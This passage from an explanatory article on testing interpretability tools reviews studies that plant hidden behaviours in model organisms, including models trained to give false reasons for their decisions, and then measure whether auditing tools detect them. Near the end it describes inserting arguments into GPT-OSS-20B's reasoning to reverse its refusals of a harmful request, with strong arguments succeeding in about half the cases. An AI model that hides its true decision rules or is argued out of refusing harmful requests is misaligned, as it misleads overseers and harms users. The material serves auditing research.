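Jonas and Kording could sort the true findings from the false ones only because they already knew how the chip worked. Chips differ from brains, and the study covered only start-up, so a method could fail on the chip and still work on neurons. But the mistake about Donkey Kong could occur in any system whose parts serve many functions, which probably includes both brains and neural networks.

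### Planting objects in photographs

Neural networks allow a more direct test, because researchers can choose what a network learns. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, into photographs of ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. They trained one classifier to name the object and another to name the scene, using the same pictures. They then confirmed that the classifiers relied on different things:

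| Classifier | Whole picture | Object removed | Scene replaced with grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the object | 91.1% | 9.7% | 93.1% |
| Names the scene | 94.0% | 95.5% | 9.8% |

An attribution method should therefore give the object's pixels higher scores for the first classifier than for the second. Yang and Kim call the difference between these scores the model contrast score. It exposes methods that avoid false alarms by finding nothing, since a map of zeros has a contrast of zero. Grad-CAM did best among the methods that produce maps. The plain gradient was among the best on two tests for false alarms but had a low contrast score, so those tests alone would have made it look better than it is.

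TCAV, which measures how strongly a network's output depends on a concept, gave the highest contrast. It has to learn the concept from examples, in this case 100 pictures with a dog and 100 without an object. Researchers could use it to confirm a suspicion about dogs, but it would not have pointed them to dogs if they hadn't thought to test for them.

Yang and Kim also tried to vary the object's importance in ten steps. They pasted a dog into every picture of one scene type, then of two, and so on up to all ten, and trained a scene classifier each time. The dog identifies bamboo forests when it appears only there, and becomes useless once it appears in every scene type. Grad-CAM and TCAV results followed this trend, while those of Guided Backpropagation hardly changed. However, the dog's importance fell less gradually than planned. Removing it from bamboo forests lowered accuracy by 14 to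 21 points for the first six classifiers, but by at most 2 for the last four. The experiment therefore mainly tests whether a method can distinguish an important feature from an unimportant one.

### Hidden decision rules in 720 language models

A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately trained to have a known, often hidden, behaviour. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, made 720 of them from a chat model with 2 billion parameters. Each one answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether to buy a car, based on ten facts about it. The team generated a random decision tree as the rule for each model, using one to four of the facts. For example, the rule might be to answer yes if the car is new and costs less than $30,000. Each model learned its rule from 100,000 examples, and the team kept only models that followed it in more than 95% of new cases.

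A third of the models learned to give only the answer, a third to give the answer and the true reason, and a third to give the answer and a false reason that mentions none of the facts in the rule. The distinction matters because a tool may seem to reveal a hidden rule that the model would have explained if asked.

To test a tool, the team gave an AI agent ten random cases with the model's answers, plus the tool's output for the same cases. The agent wrote a rule and applied it to 90 other cases. A baseline agent saw only the ten cases and answers. The table shows how often each agent correctly predicted the model's answer.

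| What the agent had besides the ten cases | No reasons | True reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradient | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| SAE latents | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Nothing, but a search over decision trees | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

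RelP changes the gradient calculation to resemble layer-wise relevance propagation. The logit lens treats a middle layer's activations as if they came from the last layer and reads off the tokens they would predict. Most of the figures have a 90% confidence interval of about ±2 points.

Only RelP and the gradient clearly helped in all three groups. When the models gave true reasons, asking them worked better than any tool.

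The last row deserves more attention than the paper gives it. It comes from a simple program that searches for decision trees consistent with the ten cases, without using the model's activations. The program beats the gradient in two of the three columns, and for models with false reasons it comes within 0.2 points of RelP. It has an unfair advantage because it is built to search for trees, the form the rules take. Still, its results show that an agent could make much of the same gain by reasoning better about the ten cases.

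The evidence for RelP is stronger for identifying which facts the rule uses. On a score that penalises both missing and wrongly named facts, RelP reached 78.4% for models without reasons, compared with 68.0% for the tree search and 61.6% for the baseline. For rules with four facts, RelP led the baseline by 22.7 points on this score but only 3.6 points on accuracy. A tree of that size has 15 decision points, and ten cases are too few to work out all the thresholds even if the agent knows the right facts.

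Zhong and colleagues also examined why the other tools failed. For the car models, they calculated how much of the variation in each tool's scores depended on whether the rule used a fact. The share was 56% for RelP, 19% for the gradient and at most about 2% for the rest. For the logit lens, 47% of the variation depended on which fact was being scored, so "colour" might score high whether or not the rule used it. The SAEs were ready-made and had not been trained on these models' activations, so SAEs trained on the fine-tuned models might do better.

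### Why a planted behaviour can be too easy to find

Success on model organisms may not carry over to models that acquired a behaviour in ordinary training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 model organisms, including models with false facts about cakes and models that gave risky financial advice. For each one, they ran the fine-tuned model and the original on 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference in their activations at each of the first five tokens:

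δ_j = average of (h_j(fine-tuned) − h_j(original)).

The differences were related to the planted behaviour even though the texts were not. Translating the differences into tokens produced words such as "culinary" for the cake model. Adding them to the model's activations made it write about cakes when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist. An AI agent with this information and five questions to each model identified the general aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of the organisms. The best agent without this information identified it for 39%, with up to 50 questions.

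The team suspects a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by representing cakes all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lies along δ with the same part from the original model. All three models they tried became worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents, and two became better at predicting ordinary text.

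Ordinary chat training, which covers many topics, left little or no trace of this kind. The 91% therefore probably overstates how well the method would find a behaviour that arose during broad training. The comparison is indirect, because chat training has no single theme for an agent to name.

Minder and colleagues recommend mixing as much unrelated text as possible into the training data while checking that the model still learns the behaviour. Adding one unrelated document for every ten about the false facts greatly weakened the traces. When the two were mixed in equal amounts, no agent averaged a grade above 2 out of 5. However, one of the three models also learned the false facts less well, and a weaker behaviour is in itself harder to find.

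### One behaviour, seven ways to train it

*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) separated the strength of a behaviour from the way a model learned it. The researchers gave models with about a billion parameters one of three harmless quirks: false facts about baking, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in answers about the military. They used three kinds of training data: example answers, documents containing the quirk, and pairs of answers with the better one marked. They used each kind with and without an equal amount of unrelated data, which made six methods. A seventh method inserted the pairs into the model's original preference training, where they made up less than 2.5% of the data.

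The team adjusted the training until the versions showed a quirk about equally often, but the tools still gave very different results. The table shows results for the submarine quirk in OLMo models. The last column gives the total probability of words related to the quirk when the logit lens is applied to the difference in activations at the last layer.

| Training data | Military answers with submarines | Probability of related words |
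|---|---|---|
| Pairs, within the original training | 80.5% | 0.034 |
| Pairs and unrelated data, afterwards | 77.5% | 0.095 |
| Pairs, afterwards | 74.9% | 0.208 |
| Example answers and unrelated data | 76.6% | 0.162 |
| Example answers | 75.2% | 0.687 |

The probabilities differ by a factor of 20, and the model that mentions submarines most often has the lowest probability. A tool's developer could report success or failure depending on which of the five models they tested. They couldn't correct for this with a general ranking of the training methods, because the order changed with the quirk, the tool and the base model.

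Retraining the baking models on the same data in a different order changed the scores much less than changing the training method did. This is some evidence that the difference between training methods wasn't due to chance, but the tools rarely found the baking quirk, and scores near zero have little room to vary.

The results can also depend on the comparison model. An ancestor is the earlier checkpoint from which all versions of the model descend. A sibling has been through ordinary preference training without the quirk, with the data in a different order. Roughly,

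difference from the ancestor = ordinary training + quirk,

difference from the sibling = quirk + variation between two training runs.

Neither isolates the quirk. Activation oracles and steering often gave similar results with both, but the logit lens gave very different ones.

To estimate noise floors, Szablewski and colleagues looked for each quirk in models that had a different quirk. For activation oracles at the middle layer, the upper bounds on false identifications were between 2.7% and 6.4%, almost entirely because of one prompt about a future with intelligent machines. At a later layer, the upper bounds were zero. The oracles' average accuracy of 41% on the trained models is well above these bounds.

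SAEs hardly rose above their noise floor. On prompts unrelated to the quirks, they exceeded it for only one of twelve models, scoring 0.062 against a floor of 0.057. The floor was the estimated 95th percentile of noise, so if the twelve results were independent, at least one would exceed it by chance about 46% of the time. The team left SAEs out of its main comparison.

### Remedies for unrealistic controls

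Mixing in unrelated data was less reliable here than in the 2025 study. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, it clearly lowered accuracy twice, raised it twice and made little difference four times. Inserting the quirk during the original training usually made it harder to find, but this requires far more computing power and access to the original data.

Distillation takes fewer resources. It trains a clean model, the student, on the answers of a model that already has the quirk. The team always used a different base model for the student. Activation oracles identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in students, compared with 41.1% in directly trained models. In students of models trained on pairs, they identified it 5.6% of the time. The quirk was often easy to identify in students of models that had only been instructed to show it, though some of these students also showed it when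 they shouldn't have.

Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on several quirks, training methods and base models, and matching the models on how often they show the behaviour. This is sensible even if no single training method is realistic. A low score doesn't make a model organism more like a natural case, since a behaviour that develops in ordinary training could leave a strong trace or a weak one. To find out which, researchers would need natural behaviours confirmed by other means.

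### Controls of graded strength

A single positive control can show that a method detects a difference of one size, but finding where the method starts to fail takes several controls of increasing strength. In an invented example, a researcher trains versions of a model that show a behaviour in 0, 10, 30 or 80% of relevant answers, using many seeds for each version, and records how often each of two methods detects the behaviour.

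| Strength | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4% | 5% |
| 10% | 6% | 35% |
| 30% | 30% | 80% |
| 80% | 97% | 98% |

A test at 80% alone would make the methods look equally good. At 10%, method A detects the behaviour barely more often than it raises a false alarm, so a negative result is little evidence that a behaviour that weak is absent. Szablewski and colleagues acknowledge that they matched the strength of each quirk across training methods but did not vary it, and they suggest varying it in future work.

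The range must include levels at which the result can change. In *Pando*, nearly every agent correctly predicted more than 90% of answers for rules with one fact, and none exceeded 61% for rules with four. RelP's lead in accuracy was largest in between, at about 6.5 points.

Reblitz-Richardson describes a false negative that was corrected by varying the strength of the intervention. The experiment inserted arguments for a harmful request into the reasoning of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to see whether it would stop refusing. The model still refused in all seven cases, but seven are too few to show that arguments can't reverse a refusal. By the usual rule of thumb, the true reversal rate could still be as high as 3/7, or about 43%. When the experiment used arguments ranging from weak to strong, the strong ones reversed six out of ten refusals, and five out of ten in a repeat.

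### When the positive control scores like a random direction

A positive control can also fail, as the moral directions in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct did when they scored 0.40 to 0.47 against a threshold of 0.557.

The score is the share of a direction's length that lies within a three-dimensional subspace for moral content. If activations varied equally in D dimensions, a random direction would typically score about √(3/D). With 4,000 dimensions that is 0.03, so a score of 0.4 would be striking. Reblitz-Richardson estimates the effective number of dimensions with the participation ratio,

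(Σλ_i)²/Σλ_i²,

where λ_i is the variance along the i-th main direction. The ratio equals the number of dimensions if all the variances are the same and approaches 1 if a single one dominates. Just before the reply it was 14.7, which gives √(3/14.7) ≈ 0.45. A random direction therefore typically scores about as high as a moral one.

At this position, the moral directions are indistinguishable from random ones. The study's claim that they score below random directions is too strong, because 0.557 is the 95th percentile for random directions and 0.45 is roughly the middle. A low score for the refusal direction would be equally uninformative under either description.

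Measuring elsewhere can help, as in the comparison of Llama and OLMo at the wrong layer. Over the words of the user's request, activations vary in many more dimensions, and the moral directions stand out from random ones. A low participation ratio is a warning, but moral directions can still stand out when it is low. GPT-OSS-20B's activations also vary in few dimensions just before its reply, yet its moral directions scored 0.53 there, above a threshold of 0.48.

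### Thresholds that almost nothing can exceed

A method can miss a known difference because its threshold is too high. In Qwen2.5-7B, the dominant dimension that inflates cosine similarities also makes random directions score high on any subspace that includes part of it. This raised the threshold for the moral subspace to 0.92 out of a possible 1, so a direction could have 90% of its length in the subspace and still fall below the threshold.

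A threshold this high produces very few false alarms, so a researcher who looked only at those would see nothing wrong, but a positive control would reveal the problem.

The two common repairs can give conflicting results. One rescales every dimension to the same variance, and the other removes each dimension that has more than 5% of the variance. After rescaling, the refusal direction scored 0.20 on the moral subspace and the comparison directions scored 0.10, which suggests that refusal is related to moral content. After removal, refusal scored 0.21 and the comparison directions scored 0.45 to 0.55, which suggests the opposite. A researcher who picked one repair after seeing both results would be choosing the conclusion, so Reblitz-Richardson advises changing the prompt format or the measurement position in such cases.
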